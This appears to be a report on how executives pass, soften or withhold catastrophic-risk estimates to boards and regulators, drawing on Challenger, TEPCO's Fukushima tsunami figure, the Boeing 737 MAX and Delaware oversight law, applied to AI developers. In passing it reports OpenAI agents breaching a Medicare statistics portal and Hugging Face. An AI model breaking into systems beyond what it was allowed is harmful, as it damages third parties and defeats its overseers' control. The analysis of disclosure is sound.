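# Disclosure of AI Failure Risk Estimates to Boards and Regulators

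## Risk estimates and the people they pass through

The people who build advanced AI, mostly researchers and engineers at the companies developing it, form views about how likely it is to fail badly. They worry most about failures in which a system causes or enables mass casualties, very large economic damage or a lasting loss of human control. A risk estimate is a judgement of how likely a stated harm is over a stated period, given as a number, a range or a rating in words. Directors and regulators have the power to act on these estimates, but they mostly depend on executives to tell them what the staff think. Law and company practice have only partly settled whether executives must do so.

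### The Challenger estimates

NASA had much the same problem with the space shuttle. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard, after hot gas burned through the O-rings in a joint of one of its solid-fuel boosters. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the report of the commission that investigated the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that people in the programme put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on a given flight at anywhere from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and management the very low ones. Feynman pointed out that, at management's figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

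NASA flew the shuttle 135 times. If *p* is the chance of a loss on one flight, and every flight carries the same independent risk, the chance of at least one loss over the programme is 1 − (1 − *p*)^135. That is about 74% on the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 and about 0.1% on management's figure of 1 in 100,000. NASA lost two shuttles, Challenger and then Columbia in 2003. The chance of two or more losses was about 39% on the engineers' figure and less than one in a million on management's.

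The risk varied between flights, and the engineers, like management, were probably too optimistic. A later NASA study put the danger at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, the last of which was Challenger's, according to a news report on the space history site collectSPACE. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, also found that the risk hardly fell over those 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with its main causes. On these numbers, the engineers underestimated the risk by a factor of about ten and management by a factor of about ten thousand.

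NASA avoided probabilities when it designed the shuttle. It had to produce some because it planned to use the shuttle to launch Galileo, a Jupiter probe with a plutonium power source, and a presidential directive required a White House safety review before any nuclear launch, IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) recounts. Analysts at NASA's Johnson Space Center went through worksheets of possible failures and gave each one a probability level. After the accident, a House committee asked how NASA had reached management's figure of 1 in 100,000. NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, answered that the number rested on engineering judgement and was also NASA's design objective. So at least part of what NASA gave the outside reviewers as an estimate was a target. Officials did not always give the same figure, either. The Los Angeles Times article *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is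 Still a Risky Ride* reported that Bryan O'Connor, a later director of shuttle operations, recalled the pre-accident estimate as 1 in 10,000.

Feynman offered two explanations for the gap and did not choose between them. Managers may have wanted to assure the government of success to keep the money coming, or they may have sincerely believed their figure, in which case they and their engineers were barely communicating. The outside reviewer is equally misinformed in both cases, but the difference matters a great deal when drafting a rule, because a ban on misleading the regulator would address only the first.

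### How an estimate changes on the way up

NASA had a formal chain for safety information. Contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready to fly, project managers at the NASA centres reviewed the certificates, and the results went to the programme manager and then to an associate administrator, who chaired the last review. Information in an AI company follows a similar path. Staff test a model and assess its dangers, executives hear that assessment and decide about release, the board hears from the executives, and regulators hear from the company. When a company sells shares to the public, it also informs investors. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (KSAT, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave investors 93 pages of risk factors in a 335-page filing.

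At each handover the sender usually knows more than the recipient and chooses what to pass on. Selective disclosure means passing on only part of what the sender knows, so that the recipient sees less risk than the sender does, even if every statement is true.

Omission is the simplest form. On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended against launching if the O-rings were colder than 53 degrees Fahrenheit. Officials at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center challenged them, and Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the top two levels of NASA management did not know about this dispute, or that a project manager had waived a formal launch constraint on the booster joint for six consecutive flights. Stanley Reinartz, the shuttle project manager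 at Marshall, confirmed to the commission that he had decided not to take the matter higher. In the evening's first telephone conference, he had heard Thiokol raise questions, while his deputy had heard it recommend a delay. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials in charge would have launched if they had known all the facts.

Softening is harder to judge, because there is often some reason for it. In the first of the Galileo studies, the contractor, J. H. Wiggins Co., noted that other solid-fuel rockets had failed catastrophically at rates between 1 in 59 and 1 in 34. The committee overseeing the contract objected that the record included motors 10 to 20 years old. It assumed a rate of 1 in 1,000 for each shuttle booster, then added a second figure of 1 in 10,000, arguing that NASA had improved the design and manufacture. Some reduction was defensible. Feynman thought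 that careful inspection and selection of parts might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but he considered 1 in 1,000 probably out of reach. IEEE Spectrum reported that analysts at Teledyne, who reviewed the Wiggins study for the Air Force in 1983, found no quantitative justification for the committee's numbers and estimated a rate of around 1 in 100. The Presidential Commission found that NASA also minimised the joint problems in ordinary internal briefings, even as those problems grew in number and severity.

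Delay is easier to document for incidents than for estimates, because an incident has a date of discovery. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that after OpenAI discovered that one of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had breached the statistics portal of Medicare in Australia, it waited a month to tell the government. The company later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its internal investigation. An executive with an uncomfortable estimate can also wait for the work to be complete, since staff can nearly always refine a number further. Unless somebody wrote down the first version, there is no date from which to measure the delay.

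Someone can also narrow the event an estimate covers without changing the number. Inspectors kept finding cracks in turbine blades inside the shuttle's main engines. The Federal Aviation Administration counts a cracked blade as a failure. NASA proposed to count only a blade that had broken through, and Feynman noted that no engine had yet failed under that definition. He allowed that NASA's reasoning might be sound if cracks always grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them, but he asked how well anyone knew that. An AI developer could similarly narrow an estimate by covering only its released models and leaving out a more capable one that its staff already use.

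Averaging hides disagreement, even though everyone's view goes into the result. Feynman collected four estimates of the chance that the main engines would make a mission fail:

| Who gave the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

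Suppose an executive wanted to give a board a single number (Feynman does not report that anyone at NASA did this). Taking the last entry as 1.5 in 100, the arithmetic mean is about 1 in 220, the median about 1 in 580 and the geometric mean about 1 in 2,100. The choice of method changes the answer about tenfold. Directors could not learn from any of the three that the most worried person thought failure 1,500 times more likely than the least worried did, or that the lowest figure came from the managers the Marshall engineers reported to.

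### What the estimate is about

Much public talk about AI risk concerns personal probabilities, which are individuals' overall judgements of how likely AI is to end in disaster, covering every developer and often several decades. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, puts the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, as Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, a list drafted in 2023, contains figures from 0.05% to nearly 100%, but the people on it did not all answer the same question. Some gave the chance of catastrophe by 2070, others gave the chance that humanity fails to survive the next 50 years, and one gave the expected loss of value from failing to align AI with human aims. Many also warned that their number was rough or changed from day to day.

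Someone deciding whether to release a model needs to estimate the chance that this model, under these safeguards, causes or enables a serious failure within a set period, such as the next twelve months. That estimate cannot be derived from a personal probability. Spreading 10% evenly over ten years gives about 1% a year, but that 1% covers the whole industry, including systems that nobody has built yet, and a person who mainly fears future superintelligence would not spread the risk evenly. An executive could consistently hold a high personal probability and a very low estimate for the model now on sale, and a board that hears only one of them may easily mistake it for the other.

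Ratings in words can hide how extreme an estimate is. The Johnson analysts rated the probability of a fracture in the booster's case or joints, which is close to what destroyed Challenger, as "remote". A separate table defined "remote" as 1 in 100,000. Without the table, a reader could take the word to mean 1 in 500 and find nothing to object to. The same problem arises when a developer calls the risk from a model "very low" without giving a number.

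The form of an estimate also matters. A point estimate is a single value, which a board can compare with a limit or use to calculate the risk over many flights. After the accident, another Galileo study put the chance of losing a shuttle between launch and release of its payload at 1 in 78, with an uncertainty of a factor of two, which gives a range from 1 in 156 to 1 in 39. Over 135 flights, the point estimate implies an 82% chance of at least one loss, and the range runs from 58% to 97%. Despite this wide range, a planner would do the same thing at either end, because even at 58% a loss is more likely than not. When a range extends to both sides of the limit a board has set, the directors know they need better evidence before deciding.

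A condition is an assumption behind an estimate, and it can change the answer more than anything else. AI Impacts records that in 2019 the AI safety researcher Adam Gleave put the chance that AI causes a significant risk of harm at 60–70% with no safety efforts, 30–40% with median efforts and 10–20% in the best case. If he had reported only the last figure, without its condition, he would have been accurate but quite misleading. For a single model, the usual condition is that safeguards work. In an invented example, the chance of serious failure is 0.1% if the safeguards hold and 5% if they do not, and there is a 10% chance that they do not. The overall risk is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or 0.59%, which is nearly six times the conditional figure of 0.1%, and most of it comes from cases where the safeguards fail.

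### What a board and a regulator do with it

A board decides for one company and can hold back a release, pay for more safeguards, set a limit on the risk the company will accept or replace the executives. To make any of these decisions, directors need the reasons behind an estimate as well as its value. Feynman's own figure for the shuttle engines is a good model because a director who disagreed with it could say exactly which step was wrong. He counted about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, with only three in the second half, and guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one surprise. That much running equals 500 missions, so he put the risk from unknown faults at 1 in 500 per engine per mission.

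Six AI companies promised their boards a larger role when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Under the accord, an independent board committee receives reports from internal teams and auditors, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) that the accord is a one-page voluntary commitment.

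A regulator acts for people who would bear the harm but have no seat on the board. It can compare estimates from different developers, get a second opinion from analysts outside the company, and demand more information when a report looks thin. For example, after OpenAI reported that its agents had broken into the software platform Hugging Face, the European Union's AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, Fischer and Presta write. That attack had already happened and had a victim who could notice it, but no outside victim can reveal a risk estimate that a company keeps to itself.

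This raises three questions for AI companies. The first is whether anyone who has an estimate of the risk of serious failure must report it to the board and regulators. The second is how a withheld estimate would be discovered if no accident had forced an inquiry. The third is what a rule could require. The Galileo review suggests that requiring a probability is not enough, because it obliged NASA to supply one and NASA gave 1 in 100,000.

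## TEPCO's tsunami estimate before Fukushima

In spring 2008, a subsidiary of the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The buildings of four of the plant's six reactors stood on ground 10 metres above the reference level of a nearby port. TEPCO gave the 15.7-metre estimate to its regulator almost three years later, on 7 March 2011. Four days after that, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami over the site, the plant lost power and three reactors melted down. Japanese courts then spent years considering whether TEPCO's executives should have acted on the estimate, but the question of whether they should have reported it received far less attention.

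### Where the figure came from

In July 2002 the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, a Japanese government body of officials and scientists, published a long-term evaluation of earthquakes off the Pacific coast. The part relevant to Fukushima covered tsunami earthquakes, which raise much larger waves than their shaking would suggest. The Headquarters counted three of these near the Japan Trench, in 1611, 1677 and 1896. It treated the strip beside the trench, from northern Sanriku down to Boso, as one region and concluded that an earthquake like the one in 1896, with a magnitude of about 8.2, could happen anywhere in it. The Headquarters put the probability of such an earthquake there at about 20% within 30 years, according to the Supreme Court of Japan's decision in the criminal case (2025).

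The 20% figure assumes that tsunami earthquakes strike at random at a constant average rate. Three in roughly 400 years is one every 133 years, so the probability of at least one in 30 years is 1 − e^(−30/133), or about 20%. This covers the whole region, so the chance of one directly off Fukushima, where nobody had recorded such an earthquake, was lower.

Disaster officials in the Cabinet Office objected to the evaluation before it was published, according to the Tokyo High Court, which heard a later suit by shareholders. They said the Headquarters had very little data and could not guarantee that such earthquakes would occur where none had before. They would have preferred that it not be published, but settled for a warning in the foreword that the probabilities contained errors. In March 2003 the Headquarters graded the reliability of its own work from A to D. It gave the tsunami earthquake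 an A for size but a C for location and probability. Of the 18 earthquakes it graded, none got a worse grade for location and only two got a worse grade for probability.

In 2003 TEPCO commissioned an analysis of the tsunami risk at the plant itself from its engineering subsidiary, whose analysts gave equal weight to the Headquarters' view and to the rival view that tsunami earthquakes recur only where they have struck before. In December 2004 they put the chance of a 10-metre tsunami at one of the reactors at slightly under 1 in 100,000 a year, or just under 0.03% over 30 years. That is several hundred times smaller than 20%, but the two figures are compatible, since one is the chance of an earthquake anywhere along the trench and the other is the chance of very high water at one plant. An executive could have truthfully quoted either figure, and the choice could have given a listener a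 very different idea of the danger. The High Court also noted that the method behind the smaller figure was still experimental.

The 15.7-metre calculation came from a regulatory review. In September 2006, after Japan revised its earthquake safety guidelines, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), the plants' regulator, ordered operators to check their existing reactors against the new guidelines and report the results. The guidelines also covered tsunamis. TEPCO asked its subsidiary to take a model of the 1896 earthquake, place it off Fukushima as the Headquarters' evaluation allowed, and calculate the waves with a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. The society itself had assumed no source of tsunami earthquakes off Fukushima. The highest result was 15.707 metres, on the south side of the site, which would put 5.7 metres of water on the ground around reactors 1 to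 4. Japan Press Weekly (2011) reported that TEPCO had prepared the plant for a tsunami of at most 5.7 metres. The calculation gave the height of the water if the earthquake happened off Fukushima, but not the probability that it would.

### What the executives heard

TEPCO's leaders first had a chance to hear about the problem on 16 February 2008, before the subsidiary had finished. Staff presented nuclear issues about once a month at a meeting they nicknamed the imperial conference because the president and chairman attended. On one slide that day, staff raised the expected tsunami height from 5.5 metres to at least 7.7 metres and warned that detailed work might raise it further. The minutes record no discussion of tsunamis.

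The head of TEPCO's earthquake centre later told prosecutors that everyone present had accepted his plan for countermeasures, while the executives denied that he had explained it at all. The High Court rejected both accounts. It thought he had probably gone through the slides briefly and that nobody had approved anything. It also suspected that he might have wanted to reduce his own responsibility, since prosecutors had questioned him as a suspect. Seventeen years after the meeting, the judges were using a slide deck and minutes with very little detail to infer what the company's most senior people had heard.

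The evidence is much better for 10 June 2008, when TEPCO's civil engineers spent more than an hour and a half briefing Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division. They told him the 15.7-metre figure for the first time and gave him a handout that set out the doubts about it. In a 2004 survey, seismologists had given an average weight of 0.6 to the view that tsunami earthquakes could strike anywhere along the trench and 0.4 to the view that none would strike off Fukushima. One professor wanted TEPCO to include the Fukushima source, and another called it a difficult question. Two other nuclear operators were preparing on the basis of the evaluation, while a third planned to ask academics to support leaving it out. The engineers also included a probability curve for the site and explained that keeping the water out would take a wall about 10 metres high, or one about 3 metres high with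 an offshore breakwater.

When Muto questioned the engineers, one admitted that the Headquarters had given no clear grounds for its view. He added that the view could not be ruled out scientifically and that TEPCO would have to adopt it to pass NISA's review, because experts involved in the review wanted it included. The briefing was good because it gave Muto, who had to decide, the estimate, the disagreement and the options.

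The same engineers planned to consult outside experts, but noted in the handout that showing them the current results carried a risk. They may have meant only that the figure was preliminary, since engineers often hesitate to circulate such figures. Still, by June 2008 they wanted management to decide how to present the results, because TEPCO's final report to NISA on Fukushima Daiichi was due in June 2009 and no wall could be ready by then.

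In July 2008 Muto decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question, and to base TEPCO's defences on its answer. In early August he explained this plan to Ichiro Takekuro, the head of the division, and told him that the calculation had produced a high tsunami estimate but that parts of the evaluation were unclear. According to Japan Press Weekly, TEPCO later said that it had needed to examine the accuracy of the results. Referring the matter to the society made some sense because the industry already used its method, and the calculation combined that method with an assumption the society had not made. But Muto could also have told NISA that he was consulting the society. Both he and Takekuro sat on TEPCO's board, which apparently never discussed the figure.

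### What NISA heard

TEPCO did mention the 2002 evaluation to NISA. In an interim report on 31 March 2008, it wrote that the earthquakes described in the evaluation would have little effect on the site, because they were tsunami earthquakes and the one in 1896 had caused no damage by shaking. That was a fair statement about shaking, the subject of the passage, and TEPCO had left tsunamis for its final report. The High Court considered the passage unimportant because TEPCO based its shaking assessment on other earthquakes. Even so, a NISA official who read it would have learned that TEPCO had looked at the evaluation and found little to worry about, just as the subsidiary was delivering its tsunami results.

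By the end of June 2009, TEPCO had still not given NISA the 15.7-metre figure. In a timeline published after the accident, TEPCO (2011) wrote that in August and September 2009 it had explained to NISA a different calculation, about the Jogan tsunami, which struck north-eastern Japan in the ninth century. So TEPCO was discussing tsunami research with its regulator while withholding the calculation with the most alarming result.

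NISA finally received the figure on 7 March 2011, at a meeting that one of its officials had requested after hearing about new research on Jogan. NISA officials later said they had told TEPCO at the meeting to take measures quickly, but TEPCO said it had received no such instruction.

### How the courts judged the failure to act

TEPCO shareholders sued five former executives for damages to be paid to the company. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay 13.321 trillion yen: about 7.08 trillion for compensation to victims, 4.62 trillion for decontamination and storage, and 1.62 trillion for decommissioning and contaminated water. According to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022), the judges thought the 2002 evaluation had "considerable scientific reliability" because leading researchers had compiled it, and they took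 a similar view of the 15.7-metre estimate. They treated Muto's referral to the engineering society as a failure to act and called the delay extremely irrational. The fifth executive, Akio Komori, had also breached his duty, but he owed nothing because his breach began only around July 2010 and the judges were not convinced that measures ordered then would have prevented the accident.

The Tokyo High Court reversed the award on 6 June 2025. It agreed that a nuclear operator has a social duty to use the latest science to prevent severe accidents, which could threaten the country's survival. But it held that directors are legally liable for failing to act only if the tsunami was foreseeable enough to require action, and that judges must weigh the possible harm against the company's duty to supply electricity. In 2008, TEPCO's two Fukushima plants produced power equal to about 23% of demand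 in its area. Applying this test, the court decided that the long-term predictions were not "pressing data" that called for immediate measures (MarketBeat, *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster*, 2025). Critics argue that such reasoning excuses executives who ignore a known and serious risk as long as it isn't imminent (U.S.-Asia Law Institute, *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*).

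The shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court, which does not appear to have ruled yet. *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11*, a March 2026 review, lists the reversal as the latest step in the case.

The criminal case had the same result. Prosecutors twice declined to bring charges, so court-appointed lawyers prosecuted Muto, Takekuro and the former chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, for negligence causing death and injury. The trial court acquitted all three in 2019. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the case against Katsumata ended when he died in 2024 and that the acquittals of the other two became final on 11 March 2025.

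The lawyers could not show that TEPCO would have finished a sea wall or other defences before the tsunami, so shutting down the plant was the only remaining measure that could have prevented the deaths. The judges therefore asked whether the executives could have foreseen a tsunami clearly enough to justify a shutdown, and decided they could not. The Supreme Court upheld this decision because the Headquarters had offered no strong positive evidence for its view, had rated the view's reliability as low, and had not persuaded nuclear safety agencies or local governments to adopt it fully.

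### Acting on an estimate and disclosing it

How reliable an estimate must be depends on how it will be used. DW's *Japan clears executives in Fukushima disaster case* reported that Takekuro told the trial court it was hard to deal with "issues that are uncertain and obscure". He had a reasonable case against closing a large power station because of a disputed calculation, but reporting the calculation required much less confidence in it. The Headquarters had published its own 20% estimate with a warning in the foreword and later a C grade, and readers could decide how much weight to give it. Muto's handout already contained nearly everything TEPCO needed to do the same: the 15.7 metres, the assumption behind it, the split among seismologists and the experimental probabilities.

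Justice Koichi Kusano agreed with the acquittals in a separate opinion attached to the Supreme Court decision, but he argued that the executives' most urgent duty was to give the government important safety information quickly. Under Japanese law the government could order an operator to modify or suspend a plant that failed technical standards, so protection did not have to depend on TEPCO's executives deciding to act. He thought the duty covered the 15.7-metre result because the evaluation carried weight even though experts disagreed about it, NISA had ordered TEPCO to report on earthquake safety, and a wave that high could do enormous damage to the site. TEPCO had failed in this duty for more than two years and ten months.

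Kusano also explained how a report might have prevented the harm. Each reactor had to stop for inspection at least every 13 months and could not restart until it met the standards. Every threatened reactor would therefore have stopped within 13 months of a government order, even if no wall had been finished. TEPCO received the calculation about 35 months before the tsunami. If it had reported the calculation at once, the government could have taken up to 22 months to issue the order and the reactors would still have been idle when the tsunami struck.

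The argument is weakest on whether the government would have issued an order at all, which Kusano said needed careful examination. NISA had known about the 2002 evaluation for years and could have demanded a calculation itself. But it did not have the result for this plant, which is much harder to dismiss than a general warning about a long stretch of coast. The possibility of an order also gave TEPCO a motive to wait, because a report that cost almost nothing to write could have led to a very expensive shutdown.

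In an opinion that did not decide the case, Kusano suggested that a prosecution for the failure to report might have been possible. The charge covered only the failure to take protective measures, so the judges never ruled on whether keeping the figure from NISA was a crime.

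## Boeing and the duty of officers to inform the board

Two of the TEPCO executives who knew the tsunami figure were directors, but Boeing's shareholders said that warnings about the 737 MAX airliner never reached Boeing's board and that the directors had never set up a way to receive them. A 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and another flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed on 10 March 2019. The crashes killed all 346 people on board the two planes.

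The shareholders sued in Delaware, where Boeing, Anthropic and OpenAI are all incorporated. *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021) decided only whether the suit could proceed, so it took the facts from the shareholders' complaint and the documents attached to it. The parties later settled for $237.5 million, before any trial tested the allegations.

### What Boeing knew about the software

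The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their position tended to pitch its nose up. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single external sensor, so one false reading could make it push the nose down when nothing was wrong. In 2016 Boeing changed the software so it could also activate at low speeds.

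Boeing's internal analyses concluded that an MCAS failure could be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to recognise and respond to it. They also assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, which made a hazardous event seem almost inconceivable. That assumption matched guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but Boeing had evidence against it. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, states that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a flight simulator in late 2012. Boeing noted the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but could find no record of sharing it with the FAA. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, said he learned of it only in 2020, while preparing for an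 interview with the committee's staff.

The FAA was also working from an old description of MCAS. The shareholders alleged that Boeing's 2014 safety assessment had not considered repeated activation, and that Boeing never updated the assessment after changing the software. In November 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 saw MCAS misbehave in a simulator at low speed and texted a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators. He still urged the FAA to leave MCAS out of its report on pilot training, and the FAA did so. A jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022.

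In January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay $2.513 billion, including $1.77 billion in compensation to airlines, to settle a criminal charge of conspiracy to defraud the United States. The settlement, which Zurn quotes, records that Boeing did not disclose the offence promptly or voluntarily and frustrated the investigation for its first six months. The shareholders added that Boeing gave the pilot's texts to the Justice Department in February 2019 but did not give them to the FAA, the safety regulator, until October. The second crash happened between those dates.

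### What the directors heard

Before the crashes, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee handled risk, but the shareholders alleged that it focused on finance and production and never discussed the MAX's safety between the start of its development and its grounding in 2019. Mid-level managers ran Boeing's main internal body for safety concerns, which had no reporting line to the board. In summer 2018 a manager at the MAX factory wrote to the head of the 737 programme that he was hesitant to put his own family on a Boeing plane. Some complaints like this reached senior executives, but none reached the directors.

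After the Lion Air crash, Boeing's risk assessment, like the FAA's, found an unacceptably high risk of another catastrophe unless the company changed MCAS. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive and chairman, first wrote to the directors a week after the crash and told them the fleet was safe. When The Wall Street Journal reported that Boeing had withheld information about the software, he told them the article was categorically false. Management's notes for an optional call on 23 November explained MCAS and a planned software update, but described the update as a further safety enhancement. If the executives followed those notes, they told the directors about the update but not how dangerous the fault was.

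The directors could have asked, since they had read the press reports and one of them had forwarded a summary to Muilenburg. But at their December meeting they set aside five minutes for a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters, and in February they decided to delay any investigation until the regulators had finished. They did not set up regular safety reporting to the board until April 2019. Muilenburg later acknowledged that better information would have supported grounding the fleet soon after the first crash.

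### The FAA's own estimate

On 3 December 2018 the FAA completed its own risk assessment, assuming that 1 pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly when MCAS activated by mistake. The FAA estimated that, unless Boeing fixed the software, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes over about 30 years, killing over 2,900 people. This estimate already allowed for an emergency directive that the FAA had issued to pilots in November. The House committee thought the 1-in-100 assumption was far too optimistic, given how long Boeing's own test pilot had taken to respond. If 1 pilot in 10 failed to respond properly, the same calculation would give more than 150 crashes.

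The FAA expected a fix by July 2019 and let the MAX keep flying in the meantime. It grounded the aircraft only on 13 March 2019, after the second crash. The headline figure of 15 crashes is not enough to work out the risk that the FAA was accepting over the seven months to July. Fewer than 400 of the aircraft were in service, so if the 15 crashes are spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft and 30 years, the chance of a crash before July was about 2%. The shareholders described an FAA estimate of one fatal crash every two to three years for the fleet already flying, which implies a chance of 18–25% over the same period. An official deciding whether to ground the aircraft needed to know which of these was right. The second crash, three months into that period, fits the higher range better, though a single event is weak evidence.

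Even when a regulator has an estimate, the officials who can act on it may not have seen it. A review board in the FAA's Seattle certification office saw the assessment on 11 December, but Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff that he was not familiar with its details. In February 2019 he and his colleagues had described the Lion Air crash to two of the committee's leaders as a "one-off". The FAA refused to tell the committee which senior officials knew about the assessment, and withheld its internal communications about the assessment. According to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019), the agency did say that it had used the result to validate its directive to pilots. That may be true, but the assessment predicted more than 15 crashes with the directive already in force.

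### How the duty of oversight developed

The duty of oversight dates from a 1996 case about Caremark International, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million in penalties and reimbursements over illegal payments to doctors. Chancellor William Allen of the Delaware Court of Chancery wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure information about such problems reaches them. He also warned that this was possibly the hardest claim in company law for a plaintiff to win. Ten years later the Delaware Supreme Court adopted the duty and held that directors breach it if they completely fail to set up a reporting system, or if they have one but consciously ignore its warnings, which lawyers call red flags.

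In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a claim of the first kind to proceed against directors of Blue Bell Creameries, whose ice cream had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The court called food safety "mission critical" for the company and held that the board had left it to management. The board had no food-safety committee, did not require managers to report on food safety and did not discuss it regularly. According to the complaint, managers had also given the directors favourable information while withholding much less favourable reports. The court counted this against the directors, because a board with a proper reporting system should have received the bad news too. Courts then applied the same principles to a drug company's compliance with federal rules and an auto parts company's financial reporting, according to Sidley's *Delaware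 Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight*.

Zurn found the allegations against Boeing remarkably similar. Boeing's lawyers said that the directors had monitored the FAA's certification of the MAX and visited Boeing's factories. She answered that they had done so to keep track of production and revenue, and that meeting a regulator's minimum requirements does not show that a board monitors safety. As evidence that the directors knew they were falling short, she relied partly on emails that one of them, Arthur Collins, wrote shortly after the second crash. He proposed spending an entire meeting on quality, and recalled that another company where he had been a director began every board meeting with product safety. Collins could have been writing with hindsight, but at this stage of the case Zurn had to draw reasonable inferences in the shareholders' favour.

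The judge let the oversight claim against the directors go ahead but dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers (its senior executives) on procedural grounds. A claim against an officer belongs to the company, and the shareholders had not shown that the board was unfit to decide whether to bring it. The judge therefore said little about what officers owe a board that does not ask for information.

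The Delaware Court of Chancery held explicitly in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023) that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight, because directors depend on officers for relevant and timely information. The case concerned the company's global head of human resources and complaints of sexual harassment. Officers must try in good faith to set up information systems within their areas of responsibility, and must deal with red flags or report them upward. O'Melveny's *Officer Oversight Liability* (2023) described the ruling as clarifying existing law, since many lawyers had long assumed that officers had this duty.

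Summaries of the ruling differ on what an officer must report. Latham & Watkins' *Delaware Chancery Court Extends Oversight Duties to Non Director Corporate Officers* refers to credible information that the company may be breaking the law. LexPlug's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation Case Brief* refers to red flags that indicate harm to the company. An AI developer could obey the law and still run a substantial risk of a disaster that would ruin it, and only the second, broader description clearly covers that risk.

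### Why bad faith is hard to prove

To prove a breach of the duty of oversight, shareholders have to show that directors or officers knew they were failing in it, not just that they did a bad job. NASA's managers may have sincerely believed that the chance of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100,000, and a sincere belief is not bad faith, however wrong it is. TEPCO's Sakae Muto could have said that he referred the tsunami figure to an engineering society because he doubted it. People who soften an estimate, narrow its scope or average out dissenting estimates can usually give a technical reason. The case is clearest when someone receives a serious written warning and then tells the board the opposite.

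Shareholders must also satisfy the rule that stopped the claims against Boeing's officers. To sue on the company's behalf without first asking the board, they have to plead specific facts showing that too many of the directors cannot judge the claim fairly, usually because those directors probably face liability themselves. This rule can protect an officer who hides a risk well. Directors who had a reasonable reporting system and did not know of the risk are unlikely to be liable, so a court will normally let them decide whether to sue the officer. Claims against directors often fail too. Goodwin (2023) reported that, five weeks after the McDonald's ruling on officers, the same judge dismissed the claims against the company's directors.

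Shareholders in these cases get much of their evidence through section 220 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, which lets them inspect company records for a proper purpose. Boeing's sparse records hurt its board. Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021) explains that the court inferred that if the documents Boeing produced did not contain evidence in the directors' favour, none existed.

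Delaware narrowed section 220 in March 2025. Shareholders can now normally get only certain formal records, including board minutes and material given to directors in connection with their decisions. They must describe their purpose and the records they want with reasonable particularity. To get other specific records, such as emails, they must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the records are necessary and essential. If a company has kept no minutes, a court can order it to produce the nearest equivalent.

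Shareholders could still cite minutes that never mention safety as evidence that a board had no reporting system, but it has become harder to prove what people knew. Zurn quoted Muilenburg's emails to the directors and Collins's proposal for a meeting on quality, and a shareholder today might not obtain either. If an executive never sent an estimate to the board, it would not be among the board's papers, and shareholders would probably learn of it only from a whistleblower, a journalist or a government investigation.

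### Whether an AI developer's board must receive a number

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies with a public purpose written into their charters. By default, Delaware law requires their directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public purpose. Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares, or in a listed company $2 million worth if that is less, can sue to enforce this balance. The company must report to shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its purpose, but the statute does not require the report to include risk estimates.

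The law protects a director's decision about how to balance competing considerations if the decision is informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgement could have approved it. A director who votes on releasing a model therefore has a good reason to ask what the safety staff think. The protection gives executives much less reason to volunteer the staff's views to the board, particularly if they decide on releases without a board vote.

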